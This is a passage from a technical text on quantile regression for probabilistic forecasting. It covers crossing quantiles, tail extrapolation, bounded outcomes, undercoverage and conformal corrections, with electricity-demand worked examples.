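The fitted quantiles are always in order at the average value of the regressors. Crossing happens far from the average, and between closely spaced levels with noisy estimates. *SOCAIRE* (2020), an air-quality system for Madrid, regresses all 99 percentiles on a point forecast, and mostly the extreme percentiles come out negative or in the wrong order.

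### Sorting the predictions

The simplest remedy for crossing is to sort the predicted quantiles for each case and assign them to the levels in increasing order. Chernozhukov, Fernández-Val and Galichon (2007), in *Quantile and Probability Curves Without Crossing*, call this "rearrangement". They prove that, for any estimator and any sample size, sorting never increases the total distance from the true quantiles over all levels.

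The case of two levels shows why. Suppose the true quantiles are a < b and the fitted ones, v and w, are in the wrong order, so v > w. Swapping them lowers the sum of squared errors by 2(v − w)(b − a), which is positive. If the true quantiles in the example are 11,700 and 12,300 MW, both fitted values are wrong by 400 MW before the swap and by 200 MW after it. With more levels, repeatedly swapping neighbours that are out of order sorts the values, and no swap raises the sum of squared errors.

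The guarantee covers only the total error across levels, so sorting can make a single level worse. If the fitted 0.25- and 0.75-quantiles had been 12,600 and 12,200 MW, sorting would have cut the error of the 0.25-quantile from 900 to 500 MW and raised the error of the 0.75-quantile from 100 to 300 MW.

Fakoor, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Flexible Model Aggregation for Quantile Regression*, prove a similar result for the summed pinball loss that holds for every outcome. With two levels, a swap leaves the sum of the max terms unchanged and lowers the sum of the τu terms by (τ − α)(v − w). In the example, the loss falls by 0.5 × 200 = 100 MW, whatever demand turns out to be.

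Sorting does not preserve coverage, though. Suppose the 0.25- and 0.75-quantiles have the correct coverage but sometimes cross, and 2% of all outcomes land between the crossed values. Sorting moves these outcomes from below the 0.25-quantile to above it, and from above the 0.75-quantile to below it, so coverage changes from 25% and 75% to 23% and 77%. Ding, Gibbs and Tibshirani (2025), in *Calibrated Multi-Level Quantile Forecasting*, construct sequences in which quantiles that are each calibrated in the long run lose their calibration when sorted. Crossing can be frequent. When they adjusted 23 levels of COVID-19 death forecasts separately, week by week, at least one pair crossed at 87% of time steps.

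Isotonic regression is an alternative to sorting that replaces neighbouring quantiles in the wrong order with their average. It has the same guarantees as sorting, but in the example it gives 12,000 MW for both quantiles, an interval of zero width. *Improving Point and Interval Estimates of Monotone Functions by Rearrangement* (Chernozhukov, Fernández-Val and Galichon, 2008) shows that isotonic regression does better when the true curve is nearly flat and sorting does better when it is steep. Quantiles usually rise steeply with the level, which favours sorting.

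Crossing can also help diagnose problems with the model. Chernozhukov and colleagues distinguish crossing caused by estimation error, which shrinks with more data, from crossing caused by a family of functions too simple for the true quantiles, which can persist even with unlimited data. They recommend richer regressors in the second case. The 12 GW example is probably of the second kind, since a straight line that fits well at 24 GW need not fit at 12 GW.

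### Fitting the levels together

A forecaster can prevent crossing during the fit by solving for all levels in one linear program with constraints of the form z′β_α ≤ z′β_τ for α < τ. *AI and physics-based weather forecasting* (2026) does this for spline-based quantile regressions of weather variables. The constraints apply at chosen values of z. Constraining the corners of a box of regressor values prevents crossing everywhere inside it, because the difference between two linear quantiles is linear.

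Fakoor and colleagues point out that constraints stabilise the fit and may make it more accurate than sorting afterwards. However, constraints add computation and prevent crossing only in the chosen region. Where a constraint binds, the coefficients no longer minimise each level's own loss, so the fit can lose the exact overall coverage that an intercept guarantees.

Neural networks usually avoid crossing by construction. Liang and colleagues start from a central quantile and make each gap between neighbouring levels equal to

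softplus(d) = log(1 + eᵈ),

where d is an unrestricted output of the network. The softplus is always positive, so the levels cannot cross. *Forecasting Multivariate Time Series under Predictive Heterogeneity* (2026) uses the same device but starts from the lowest level, which means that an error in the lowest quantile carries over into every level above it. The strict positivity is a drawback for outcomes such as daily rainfall, where several quantiles should equal exactly zero and softplus increments can only approach that.

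For linear regressions on forecast errors, sorting the predicted quantiles is a sensible default because it takes almost no computation and works for any regressor values.

### From a list of levels to a distribution

Users often need a quantile at a level the forecaster did not fit, or the probability of exceeding some threshold. Linear interpolation between the fitted quantiles is usually enough. If the 0.75-quantile of demand is 24,800 MW and the 0.9-quantile is 25,300 MW, then 25,000 MW is 40% of the way between them, so the probability that demand is at or below 25,000 MW is 0.75 + 0.4 × 0.15 = 0.81.

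In *t0*, Meyer, Sole and colleagues (2026) tested interpolation on a pretrained forecasting model with five quantile levels between 0.1 and 0.9. Over the 97 tasks of a public benchmark, coverage at six interpolated levels was within 1.1 percentage points of nominal, compared with 1.3 points for the model's own levels.

Straight lines between the predicted quantiles imply a density that is constant between levels and jumps at each one. This hardly affects coverage, but it matters if the density itself is needed. Smooth monotone curves remove the jumps, though *Simulation-Based Inference with Quantile Regression* (2024) found that a common cubic version leaves visible artefacts in the density because polynomials fit a decaying tail badly.

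Interpolation stops at the outermost level. The software that Meyer and colleagues released with their model returns the 0.1-quantile for any lower level and the 0.9-quantile for any higher one, so its "0.01-quantile" covered 10.9% of outcomes. They then tried an exponential tail through the two outermost levels on each side. In the upper tail, with levels 0.75 and 0.9, it is

q_τ = q₀.₉ + (q₀.₉ − q₀.₇₅) · log(0.1/(1 − τ)) / log(0.25/0.1).

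Coverage at the 0.01 level became 1.6%, and at 0.99 it rose from 89.3% to 98.4%, with no retraining.

The choice of curve still affects the extreme quantiles. For the demand figures above, the exponential tail puts the 0.99-quantile at 26,560 MW. A normal tail through the same two points puts it at 26,160 MW, which is 400 MW lower solely because of the assumed shape. The normal tail is one of the forms allowed by the method in *Comparing trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 cases and deaths* (2022).

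### How much the errors reveal about extreme levels

Fitting the 0.99-quantile directly avoids assuming a shape but requires many errors. The share of n independent errors that fall at or below the true τ-quantile varies around τ with variance τ(1 − τ)/n, like the share of heads in n tosses of a biased coin. To make up a small shortfall in that share, the estimated quantile has to move by the shortfall divided by the density f at the quantile. The variance of the estimate is therefore approximately

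τ(1 − τ) / (n f²).

The table shows this for a standard normal distribution and for an exponential one with the same variance. The standard errors are for 1,000 forecast errors with a standard deviation of 1,000 MW.

| Level τ | Variance, normal | Standard error, normal | Variance, exponential | Standard error, exponential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.6/n | 40 MW | 1/n | 32 MW |
| 0.95 | 4.5/n | 67 MW | 19/n | 138 MW |
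| 0.99 | 13.9/n | 118 MW | 99/n | 315 MW |

*Tail models and the statistical limit of accuracy in risk assessment* (2019) reports that both the bias and the variance of an extreme quantile estimate grow as tails get heavier. The formula is also optimistic for half-hourly demand, because neighbouring half hours share the same weather and their errors are far from independent.

When a constant is fitted to n errors at a level τ above 1 − 1/n, the total pinball loss falls until the constant reaches the largest error, so the fit returns that error for every such level. With 1,000 errors, the estimates of the 0.9995-quantile and the 0.999999-quantile are therefore the same. If the errors are independent, the chance that none of the 1,000 exceeds the true 0.9999-quantile is 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 90%. Such a sample contains no information about the shape of the tail beyond that quantile.

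Adding regressors lowers the limit further. If only 50 of the 1,000 errors come from volatile evenings, and the model fits a separate quantile for them, the limit there is 0.98. *Functional kernel estimators of large conditional quantiles* (2011) gives the general condition that enough past cases near the situation x must lie beyond the value in question.

### Fitting the tail

Network operators need quantiles at extreme levels. Browell and Fasiolo (2021), in *Probabilistic Forecasting of Regional Net-load with Conditional Extremes and Gridded NWP*, note that a reserve sufficient for all but four hours a year corresponds to a tail probability of about 0.0005. They fitted linear quantile regressions to the errors of a mean forecast for 14 British regions, using half-hourly data from 2014 to 2017. Even with about 70,000 half hours per region, the quantiles below 1% and above 99% were miscalibrated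 in every region.

They kept quantile regression for the middle, up to the 0.975 level in most regions and 0.95 in four, and replaced the tails with a generalised Pareto distribution. Extreme value theory shows that, for a wide class of distributions, the amount v by which an outcome exceeds a high threshold approximately follows this form:

P(excess > v) = (1 + ξv/s)^(−1/ξ).

The scale s sets the size of a typical excess. The shape ξ sets how fast the tail decays. A positive ξ gives a heavy tail, zero gives an exponential one, and a negative ξ gives the excess an upper limit of −s/ξ. Browell and Fasiolo let s depend on wind speed, sunshine and the expected net load, and kept ξ constant. The resulting tails were consistent with calibration on data from 2018.

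Letting the tail's scale vary also reduced the required reserve compared with a constant scale, by 3.2% at a tail probability of 0.25% and by 24.6% at 0.01%. The requirement was lower in 56% to 81% of half hours and higher in the others, when the weather made errors larger. A year has 17,520 half hours, so fewer than two outcomes per region should fall beyond the 0.01% level, too few to check whether the 24.6% smaller reserve was still enough.

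Extrapolation is sensitive to ξ, which the forecaster has to estimate from the few errors beyond the threshold. Suppose 50 of 1,000 errors exceed the 0.95-quantile and the fitted scale is 400 MW. The distance from the 0.95-quantile to higher ones is then:

| Shape ξ | To the 0.99-quantile | To the 0.9995-quantile |
|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 550 MW | 1,200 MW |
| 0 | 640 MW | 1,840 MW |
| 0.2 | 760 MW | 3,020 MW |

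With 50 excesses the standard error of ξ is about 0.14, so an estimate of zero is compatible with all three rows. The tail model is useful at 0.99, where the rows differ by about 200 MW, but at 0.9995 its estimate could be wrong by more than a gigawatt.

### Impossible values

A wind farm with a capacity of 100 MW cannot produce 107 MW, but a forecast of 95 MW plus an error quantile of 12 MW gives that value. Symmetric distributions can also give impossible values. *Probabilistic Wind Power Forecasting with Tree-Based Machine Learning and Weather Ensembles* (Bruninx, van Binsbergen and colleagues, 2026) shows a day with very little wind at a Belgian offshore farm, when intervals from a normal distribution include negative power but those from quantile regression do not. The quantile regression fits the power itself with decision trees, whose predictions stay close to the range of past outcomes.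 Fitting the errors instead removes that protection.

Clipping repairs impossible values by moving any predicted quantile outside the limits to the nearest limit, as Taylor and Jeon did. It can never raise the pinball loss. If q is above capacity C, the outcome cannot exceed C, so replacing q by C cuts the loss by (1 − τ)(q − C). Clipping also keeps the quantiles in order. But a clipped quantile can still be miscalibrated. If capacity is 100 MW, the true 0.9-quantile is 97 MW and the fitted one is 107 MW, the clipped value of 100 MW still covers every outcome instead of 90% of them.

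Transforming the outcome keeps every quantile inside the limits. For an outcome between 0 and C, the usual choice is the logit, log(y/(C − y)), which runs from minus to plus infinity. The forecaster computes errors between transformed outcomes and transformed forecasts, fits their quantiles, adds them to the transformed forecast and converts back. The converted values are still quantiles of the outcome, as with logarithms. If the 0.1- and 0.9-quantiles of the transformed error are −1 and +1, a forecast of 50 MW on the 100 MW farm gives an interval from 26.9 to 73.1 MW, and a forecast of 95 MW gives one from 87.5 to 98.1 MW. The interval narrows near capacity without any extra regressor.

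The logit is infinite at 0 and at C, which is a problem because wind farms often produce exactly zero power. This matters less for outcomes, since the size of an extreme error does not affect the fit. Any very large negative number can replace the logit of a zero outcome, provided the fitted quantile stays above it. This does not work for a forecast of exactly zero, which the forecaster has to replace with some small positive number that then determines the interval.

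The remaining option is to leave the outcome unchanged and choose regressors that shrink the error range near the limits. With the single regressor f(1 − f/C) and no intercept, the predictive quantile is f + βf(1 − f/C), which stays between 0 and C for any forecast in that range if β is between −1 and 1. With β = 0.5, the upper quantile is 62.5 MW for a forecast of 50 and 97.4 MW for a forecast of 95. But this model assigns no uncertainty to a forecast of zero, and without an intercept it loses the guarantee on overall coverage. With an intercept, or the splines that Nielsen and colleagues used for wind power, the width near the limits is estimated from the errors, though some quantiles may again fall outside the limits. Clipping those few is a small correction, and it should come after any other adjustment that could push a quantile back over the limit.

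## Why fitted quantiles cover too little, and how to correct them

The quantile that minimises the expected pinball loss covers exactly the stated share of outcomes. In practice, a forecaster minimises the total loss over a sample of past errors, and the fitted quantile follows that sample too closely. As a result, an upper quantile tends to be too low for new cases, and a lower quantile too high.

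### A constant fitted to ten errors

We return to the ten errors −6, −4, −3, −2, −2, −1, 0, 2, 5, 11 and consider an eleventh that has not yet arrived. We assume that the eleven are exchangeable, meaning that every order of arrival is equally likely, as it is for independent draws from one distribution. The new error is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 (smallest) to 11 (largest). It falls at or below the k-th smallest old error if its rank is k or lower, which has probability k/11. With n old errors, the probability is k/(n + 1).

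At τ = 0.9, every value from 5 to 11 minimises the total loss. The ninth smallest error is 5, which covers a new error with probability 9/11, or 82%. The tenth smallest is 11, which covers 91%. A forecaster who follows the convention of choosing the smallest minimiser issues 5. It covers nine of the ten old errors, but new errors exceed it 18% of the time instead of 10%.

When the fitted quantile is a single constant, the undercoverage shrinks quickly with more data. The fit returns the ⌈nτ⌉-th smallest of the n errors, where the brackets mean rounding up. At τ = 0.9, it covers on average 89.1% of new errors when n is 100 and 89.9% when n is 1,000.

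### What regressors add to the shortfall

The shortfall is much larger when the quantile depends on many regressors. Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Under-Coverage Bias in Uncertainty Estimation*, worked out its size for a linear quantile regression with d normally distributed regressors and a constant. Their model is correct, so the true quantile really is linear, and n and d grow in proportion. For τ above one half and small d/n, coverage on new cases is approximately

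τ − (τ − ½) · d/n.

With ten cases per regressor, a fitted 0.9-quantile covers about 86% of outcomes. Lower quantiles err by the same amount in the other direction, so a fitted 0.1-quantile covers about 14%, and the 80% interval between the two contains only about 72%.

The formula equals (1 − d/n)·τ + (d/n)·½, a weighted average of the stated level and one half. It holds only for small d/n, but coverage can also be near one half at the other extreme, where there are more regressors than cases and the fit can pass through every observation. Bai and colleagues show that, for symmetric noise, gradient descent then produces a "quantile" that covers about 50% of new outcomes, whatever the value of τ.

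Fitted quantiles cover too little mainly because of error in the slope coefficients, which makes the quantile too high in some situations and too low in others. A quantile that is too low loses more coverage than one that is too high by the same amount gains, because the density of outcomes is lower further into the tail. For example, suppose the errors are normal with standard deviation 1. At d/n = 0.1 and τ = 0.9, the typical gap between the fitted and true quantile is about 0.54. The fitted quantile covers 97% of outcomes where it is 0.54 too high and 77% where it is 0.54 too low, which averages to 87% instead of the intended 90%.

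The remaining point or so comes from the intercept. Write f for the density of the errors at the true quantile and f′ for its slope there. To first order, the changes in coverage are

- from the slope coefficients: (d/n) · τ(1 − τ)f′/(2f²)
- from the intercept: −(d/n) · τ(1 − τ)f′/(2f²) − (d/n)(τ − ½).

The total is the same for every error distribution because the terms that depend on the distribution's shape cancel. In the example, normal errors make the intercept slightly too low, which lowers coverage by 0.7 points. An exponential upper tail makes it slightly too high, which raises coverage by 0.5 points, but the slopes then lower coverage by 4.5 points. Bai and colleagues also prove that slope errors cause under-coverage when the regressors are not normal and the spread of the errors varies with them, provided the noise is symmetric with a single peak and τ is above 0.75.

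Their 2021 experiments on real data show how much worse a flexible model can be. They fitted the 0.9-quantile of the outcome with a linear model and with three-layer neural networks with 64 or 512 units per layer.

| Data | Regressors | Training cases | Linear | Network, 64 units | Network, 512 units |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crime rates of communities | 100 | 1,599 | 88.6% | 76.5% | 63.1% |
| School test scores | 39 | 1,728 | 89.5% | 83.1% | 69.7% |
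| Bicycle hire | 18 | 8,708 | 89.6% | 88.8% | 87.7% |
| Medical spending | 139 | 12,524 | 90.0% | 83.8% | 73.1% |

When they froze every layer of the larger network except the last, coverage returned to between 88% and 90%. The linear model lost more than a percentage point of coverage only on the crime data, where d/n is about 0.06.

The formula can overstate the loss of coverage on real data. In a test on medical spending, Bai and colleagues cut the training set until d/n was 0.2, where the formula predicts 82% coverage, but the linear fit covered 87%. Coverage was almost the same when they simulated outcomes from a linear model with the same regressors, so a wrong model does not explain the difference. The regressors were not normal, and gradient descent may have stopped short of the exact minimum, which would have limited the overfitting.

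### Why a regression on forecast errors suffers less

The d in the formula counts only the regressors of the quantile regression. A neural forecaster may have millions of parameters, but they don't enter d/n if the errors come from cases outside its training data. A regression of 1,000 such errors on four regressors has d/n = 0.004, and its 0.9-quantile undercovers by about 0.2 percentage points. A linear quantile regression of the outcome on 100 raw inputs for the same 1,000 cases would undercover by about 4 points.

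Quantile Regression Averaging is at greater risk of covering too little. For Nowotarski and Weron's 12 forecasts and 224 days, the formula gives a shortfall of 2.4 points at each end of a 90% interval, or almost 5 points in total, although their intervals covered slightly too much. Dependence between neighbouring cases also raises the effective d/n above the value calculated from the raw counts.

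### Raising the level or the constant

A forecaster who knows the shortfall can aim higher. Setting the formula equal to the target and solving for the level gives

τ′ = (τ − ½·d/n) / (1 − d/n).

For τ = 0.9 and d/n = 0.1, the adjusted level is 0.85/0.9 ≈ 0.944, so a regression fitted at level 0.944 should cover about 90% of new outcomes. Gibbs, Cherian and Candès (2025), in *Correcting the Coverage Bias of Quantile Regression*, credit a similar formula to Bai and colleagues but print 1 − ½·d/n in the denominator. That version gives 0.895, which is below 0.9 and would make the under-coverage worse, so it is probably a misprint.

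The formula depends on a stylised model. Gibbs and colleagues instead measure leave-one-out coverage, which is the share of past cases whose outcome falls at or below the prediction from a regression fitted to all the other cases. This estimates coverage on new data because no case influences its own prediction, and all the data can still be used for fitting.

Computing leave-one-out coverage directly takes n refits for every level the forecaster tries. Gibbs and colleagues prove that one fit can replace these refits. Let V(y) be the minimum total loss when the outcome of case i is y and all other cases stay as they are. V is convex, and it is smallest when y equals the prediction from the fit without case i, because case i then adds no loss and the other cases are at their own minimum. So V is rising at the actual outcome if that outcome lies above the leave-one-out prediction, and falling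 if it lies below. The slope of V at the actual outcome is the dual variable of case i, which linear-programming software returns with the coefficients. Apart from ties, the share of cases with a negative dual variable is therefore the leave-one-out coverage.

For the ten errors at τ = 0.75, the fitted constant is 2 and covers eight of them. If the error of 2 rises slightly, the constant rises with it. For each unit of increase, the loss rises by 0.25 on each of the seven errors below and falls by 0.75 on each of the two above, so the total loss rises by 0.25. The dual variable is therefore positive, and the fit without this case is lower, at 0, which doesn't cover the error of 2. So leave-one-out coverage is 70%, against 80% in the sample. By the ranking argument, the true coverage for a new error is 8/11, or 73%.

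The forecaster can correct a regression by searching for the level at which leave-one-out coverage matches the target. In simulations by Gibbs and colleagues with 300 cases and τ = 0.9, the coverage of plain quantile regression was visibly off with 15 regressors, and with 90 it missed more than twice as often as intended. Adjusting the level corrected this as long as the ratio of regressors to cases, d/n, was at most about 0.1. Above that, even a level close to 1 covered too little. The inverted formula gives a similar limit, since τ′ reaches 1 at d/n = 0.2.

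For higher ratios they add a ridge penalty, a multiple of the sum of squared slopes, which keeps the slopes small. Many combinations of penalty and level then give the right leave-one-out coverage, and they choose the one whose misses are least correlated with any regressor. Keeping the level at 0.9 and increasing only the penalty also works, but it shrinks the slopes more than necessary and estimates them less accurately.

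Their alternative, the additive adjustment, keeps the quantile level fixed and raises the constant. The forecaster sets the constant to some value c, fits only the slopes, and increases c until leave-one-out coverage reaches the target. This works with a penalty, but without one it also fails when d/n is high. At d/n of 0.3 or more, the fitted quantile still covered too little with a constant of ten noise standard deviations, presumably because the slopes tilted the fit back towards the data.

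Gibbs and colleagues tested both adjustments on crime rates, with 400 training cases and up to 99 regressors, and on the number of times people shared news articles, with 200 cases and up to 55. The coverage of plain quantile regression fell as they added regressors. Both adjustments kept the coverage of 90% intervals at about 90% and gave the narrowest intervals of all the methods with correct coverage.

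### The conformal correction

Leave-one-out estimates are accurate for large samples under modelling assumptions. A third approach guarantees coverage for any sample size and any model. For a constant, it replaces the ⌈nτ⌉-th smallest error with the ⌈(n + 1)τ⌉-th smallest. With ten errors and τ = 0.9, it uses the tenth smallest error instead of the ninth, so the forecaster issues 11 instead of 5. The ranking rule comes from conformal prediction, a general method that Vladimir Vovk and co-authors developed for building prediction sets.

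With regressors, the forecaster first sets m cases aside and fits the coefficients β̂ on the rest. The steps are then:

1. For each held-out case, compute the score sᵢ = eᵢ − zᵢ′β̂, the amount by which the error exceeded its fitted quantile.
2. Sort the scores and let Q be the k-th smallest, with k = ⌈(m + 1)τ⌉.
3. For a new case, issue f(x) + z′β̂ + Q.

The proof uses the same ranking argument. Let s be the score of the new case. The coefficients come from other data, so if the held-out cases and the new one are exchangeable, their m + 1 scores are too. The outcome falls at or below the issued quantile exactly when s ≤ Q. Without ties, that happens when s ranks k-th or lower among all m + 1 scores, which has probability k/(m + 1). Since k is at least (m + 1)τ and less than (m + 1)τ + 1,

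τ ≤ coverage < τ + 1/(m + 1).

Ties can only raise the coverage, so the lower bound holds with or without them. It holds even if the quantile regression fits badly.

Suppose a forecaster holds out 99 evenings, and demand exceeds the fitted 0.9-quantile on 16 of them. The forecaster scores each evening by demand minus the fitted quantile and takes the 90th smallest score. If that score is 140 MW, the forecaster adds 140 MW to every future 0.9-quantile. If demand had stayed below the fitted quantile on 95 evenings instead, the 90th smallest score would be negative, and the correction would lower future quantiles.

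A lower quantile should err toward covering too little, because covering too much makes the lower limit too high. The forecaster therefore rounds down and takes the ⌊(m + 1)τ⌋-th smallest score, which gives coverage of at most τ. Extreme levels need many held-out cases because the rank k cannot exceed m. At least 9 cases are needed at τ = 0.9, 99 at 0.99 and 1,999 at 0.9995. With fewer, only an infinite quantile has a coverage guarantee.

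*Conformalized Quantile Regression* (Romano, Patterson and Candès, 2019) introduced this combination of quantile regression and conformal prediction. Its main version corrects both ends of an interval with one number. The score is the larger of "lower end minus outcome" and "outcome minus upper end", so it is positive when the outcome lies outside the interval and negative or zero when it lies inside. For stated coverage 1 − α, the shift is the score whose rank, counting from the smallest, is (m + 1)(1 − α) rounded up. Both ends move outwards by the shift, or inwards if it is negative.

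The comparison of methods used 11 datasets, a coverage target of 90%, and 20 random splits per experiment. Interval widths are divided by the average size of the outcome.

| Method | Coverage | Average width |
|---|---|---|
| Mean forecast from a network, same conformal width for every case | 89.9% | 2.16 |
| Quantile network, uncorrected | 88.5% | 1.49 |
| Quantile network, corrected | 90.1% | 1.40 |
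| Quantile forest, uncorrected | 92.6% | 2.23 |
| Quantile forest, corrected | 90.3% | 1.41 |

Fixed-width conformal intervals have the right overall coverage, but they are about 50% wider than those of the corrected quantile network. The correction also narrowed the forest's intervals, though part of that gain came from Romano and colleagues tuning the corrected forest's quantile levels by cross-validation.

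A single shift for both ends guarantees the coverage of the interval but not of each quantile. The misses could all be on one side, which matters to a network operator who pays nine times as much for a shortfall as for a surplus. Correcting each quantile separately, as in the steps above, guarantees the coverage of each one, but it raised the average interval width for the network from 1.40 to 1.58. When a forecast has several quantile levels, sorting them before the correction preserves the guarantee, because the proof holds for any fitted function, but sorting them afterwards can break it.

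Whether the guarantee justifies holding out data depends on the model. It clearly does for a neural network that covers 63% instead of 90%. With 1,000 errors and four regressors, the guarantee raises average coverage by about 0.2 percentage points, and holding out half the sample makes the fitted coefficients noisier. Gibbs and colleagues found that holding out a quarter of their cases gave wider intervals than the level adjustment did. A regression with only a constant needs no held-out data, because the forecaster can apply the ranking rule to all n errors.

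### What the guarantee leaves out

The guarantee is an average over all possible held-out calibration sets, but the forecaster has only one. If the scores are distinct, the coverage from a particular held-out set varies around k/(m + 1) with a standard deviation of about √(τ(1 − τ)/m). For 99 cases at τ = 0.9, this is 3 percentage points, and about one held-out set in ten gives coverage below 86%. With 1,000 cases, the standard deviation is under 1 percentage point. A cautious forecaster can use a higher rank. With 99 cases, using the 94th smallest score instead of the 90th gives coverage of at least 90% in about 94 held-out sets out of 100.

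The guarantee also holds only on average over situations. If the calm and volatile evenings of earlier sections share a single number, it can have exactly 90% overall coverage and still cover too few volatile evenings. The conformal correction moves every quantile by the same Q, so it cannot fix this. Fixing it requires including the indicator for volatile evenings in the regression.

No method can guarantee the right coverage in every situation without assumptions about the distribution. *Conditional predictive inference with $L^k$-coverage control* (2025) summarises the result, which goes back to Vovk and to Lei and Wasserman, that any method with such a guarantee must issue a trivial prediction set if the regressors are continuous. No past evening had exactly tomorrow's temperature of, say, 3.27 degrees, so past errors are compatible with a distribution in which errors are a thousand times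 larger at temperatures extremely close to 3.27 and of the usual size everywhere else. To guarantee 90% coverage at every temperature for every possible distribution, the intervals would have to cover those errors and still larger ones, so they would have to be infinitely wide.

Exchangeability is an assumption too, and forecast errors often violate it, as the next section describes.

### Coverage for groups of cases

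*The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) looks for achievable goals weaker than full conditional coverage. The most practical is correct coverage within groups that the forecaster names in advance. If the groups don't overlap, the forecaster can rank each group's scores separately. With 50 volatile evenings and τ = 0.9, the correction for those evenings is their 46th smallest score. The proof applies within each group, but each group needs enough cases of its own.

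Overlapping groups, such as cold days and public holidays, need a different method. *Conformal Prediction with Conditional Guarantees* (Gibbs, Cherian and Candès, 2023) gives one, based on reinterpreting the conformal correction for a constant as a quantile regression that includes the case to be predicted. In this version, the forecaster adds the new case to the sample with a trial value for its error, refits the constant on all n + 1 errors, and accepts the trial value if it is at or below the fit. The accepted values are exactly those up to the ⌈(n + 1)τ⌉-th smallest old error, which is the limit the conformal correction sets.

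Gibbs and colleagues do the same with regressors, using one indicator for each group. As an earlier section showed, the minimum of the pinball loss makes the coverage errors sum to zero within each group, apart from the few cases that lie exactly on the fitted surface. The new case is now one of those in the sum, and by exchangeability it is no different from the rest, so its coverage is right in every group. More precisely, coverage in a group that makes up a share p of all cases is at least τ. If the errors have a continuous distribution, it is at most

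τ + (number of groups) / ((n + 1)p).

With 1,000 errors and two groups of equal size, that is between 90% and 90.4%. With many small groups the upper limit becomes useless.

The excess arises because the method counts a new case on the fitted surface as covered. A randomised version decides these cases by a random draw, which makes coverage exactly τ in every group. But in the 2025 paper by the same three people, simulations with 40 regressors and 200 cases showed the average cutoff changing by a factor of almost 2.5 depending on the draw, and the miss rate ranging from half to twice the target. On the crime and news data, the randomised method gave the widest intervals, up to twice the median width of the level adjustment. It also needs extra computation for every new forecast.

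The same paper also replaces the random draw with a fixed threshold estimated from the dual variables of the original fit. This version is deterministic, and its misses were almost as uncorrelated with the regressors as those of the randomised one, but its guarantee holds only in large samples and is no longer exact. For a small regression on forecast errors, the choice matters little because the effect of the draw vanishes as d/n approaches zero.

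### Fitting for coverage in each situation

Without a guarantee, a forecaster can still try to make coverage as even as possible across situations. *A unified theory of conditional coverage in conformal prediction with applications* (Min, Peng and Zou, 2026) bounds the coverage error in a given situation by the error in estimating the scores, the noise from a finite calibration sample, and a mismatch that remains because the cutoff from the calibration data differs from the right one for that situation. For conformalized quantile regression, a larger calibration sample reduces only the noise. The mismatch shrinks only if the scores have nearly the same distribution in every situation, which requires a good quantile regression.

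Chen and Li (2026), in *Colorful Pinball*, argue that the plain pinball loss is not quite the right tool for that regression. If the fitted quantile misses the true one by a small amount δ, and f is the density at the true quantile, then

- the excess pinball loss is about ½fδ², as an earlier section showed
- the squared coverage error is about f²δ².

For small gaps between the fitted and true quantiles, the squared coverage error equals the excess pinball loss times a factor proportional to f, the density at the quantile. Suppose the fitted 0.9-quantile is 0.3 too low on every evening, so that it covers 84% of calm evenings and 88% of volatile ones. The density is three times as high on calm evenings, so the squared coverage error there is nine times as large, while the excess pinball loss is only about three times as large. Plain quantile regression therefore gives too little weight to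 the situations in which a small error in the quantile changes coverage most. Chen and Li multiply each case's loss by an estimate of f, which makes the excess loss roughly proportional to the squared coverage error.

The forecaster doesn't know the density f but can estimate it from two neighbouring quantiles. For the fitted 0.88- and 0.92-quantiles, the estimate is 0.04 divided by the gap between them, so a smaller gap means a higher density. Chen and Li apply this to the absolute errors of an existing forecaster. They train a network on 40% of the calibration data to predict three neighbouring quantiles with the plain loss, retrain only its central output on another 40% with the weighted loss, and use the remaining 20% for the conformal correction. They cap the weights and mix the weighted loss with the plain one to stop a tiny gap from producing an enormous weight.

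They tested the method on eight datasets with a target coverage of 90%, and the table shows the average results. "Typical coverage error" is the root-mean-square gap between 90% and the coverage within clusters of similar cases. "Worst slice" is the lowest coverage a search found in any slice of the data.

| Method | Typical coverage error (points) | Coverage in the worst slice |
|---|---|---|
| Same conformal width for every case | 10.6 | 72% |
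| Conformalized quantile regression | 5.5 | 83% |
| Plain quantile regression on absolute errors, then conformal correction | 3.8 | 85% |
| Density-weighted quantile regression on absolute errors, then conformal correction | 2.8 | 88% |

Most of the improvement comes from fitting quantiles to a frozen forecaster's errors, and the weights add less. The version that uses quantile regression on the errors also beat conformalized quantile regression, which here meant training new networks to predict the outcome's quantiles directly.

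The weights rely on δ being small and can do harm when it is not. If the forecaster has to issue one number for both kinds of evening, weights of three to one move it from 2.58 to 1.75 and cut coverage on volatile evenings from 80.5% to 72%. A conformal correction would move the number back to about 2.58, so the weighting would achieve nothing. Chen and Li therefore start with the plain loss, so that the weights act on a fit that is already close.

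The method also needs plenty of data. It was tested on calibration sets of about 2,400 to 14,000 cases, and the three-way split leaves only a fifth of these for the final correction. A forecaster with a few hundred past errors is better off with a linear quantile regression on a handful of regressors, including an indicator for each group that matters.

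## Keeping the quantiles right when conditions change

The conformal correction guarantees coverage only if new errors are exchangeable with old ones, and the errors of a time series rarely are. Neighbouring errors tend to be correlated, so misses come in runs. Suppose errors are normal with a standard deviation of 1,000 MW, and each has a correlation of 0.8 with the next. The 0.9-quantile, 1,282 MW, covers 90% of errors in the long run. But after an error of 1,282 MW, the next error has a mean of 1,025 MW and a standard deviation of 600 MW, so the same quantile covers it only 67% of the time.

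The spread of the errors also changes. If the standard deviation rises by half, the old 0.9-quantile covers only 80% of new errors. If forecasters switch to a better weather model that halves the standard deviation, the old quantile covers 99.5%, and the operator pays for reserve that it almost never needs.

Without any assumption about the data, only infinitely wide intervals could guarantee coverage at a given time, as Angelopoulos, Candès and Tibshirani point out in *Conformal PID Control for Time Series Prediction* (2023). Forecasters can still fit the quantiles to recent errors, or correct them after each new error so that coverage matches the target over time.

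### Refitting on a rolling window

The forecaster refits the quantiles on a rolling window of the latest n errors. A long window includes errors from outdated conditions, and a short one includes too few errors to estimate the quantiles well.

Suppose the true 0.9-quantile rises by 5 MW a day, and there is one independent normal error per day with a standard deviation of 1,000 MW. A window of n days estimates roughly the quantile at its midpoint, so the estimate lags by about 2.5n MW. The estimate's standard error is 1,709/√n MW, by the formula for extreme levels given earlier.

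| Window | Lag | Standard error | Root-mean-square error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 75 MW | 312 MW | 321 MW |
| 62 days | 155 MW | 217 MW | 267 MW |
| 365 days | 913 MW | 89 MW | 917 MW |

The best window is about 62 days, but it would be 39 days if the quantile drifted twice as fast. At the 0.99 level, where the estimate is noisier, it would be 104 days, so no single length suits every level.

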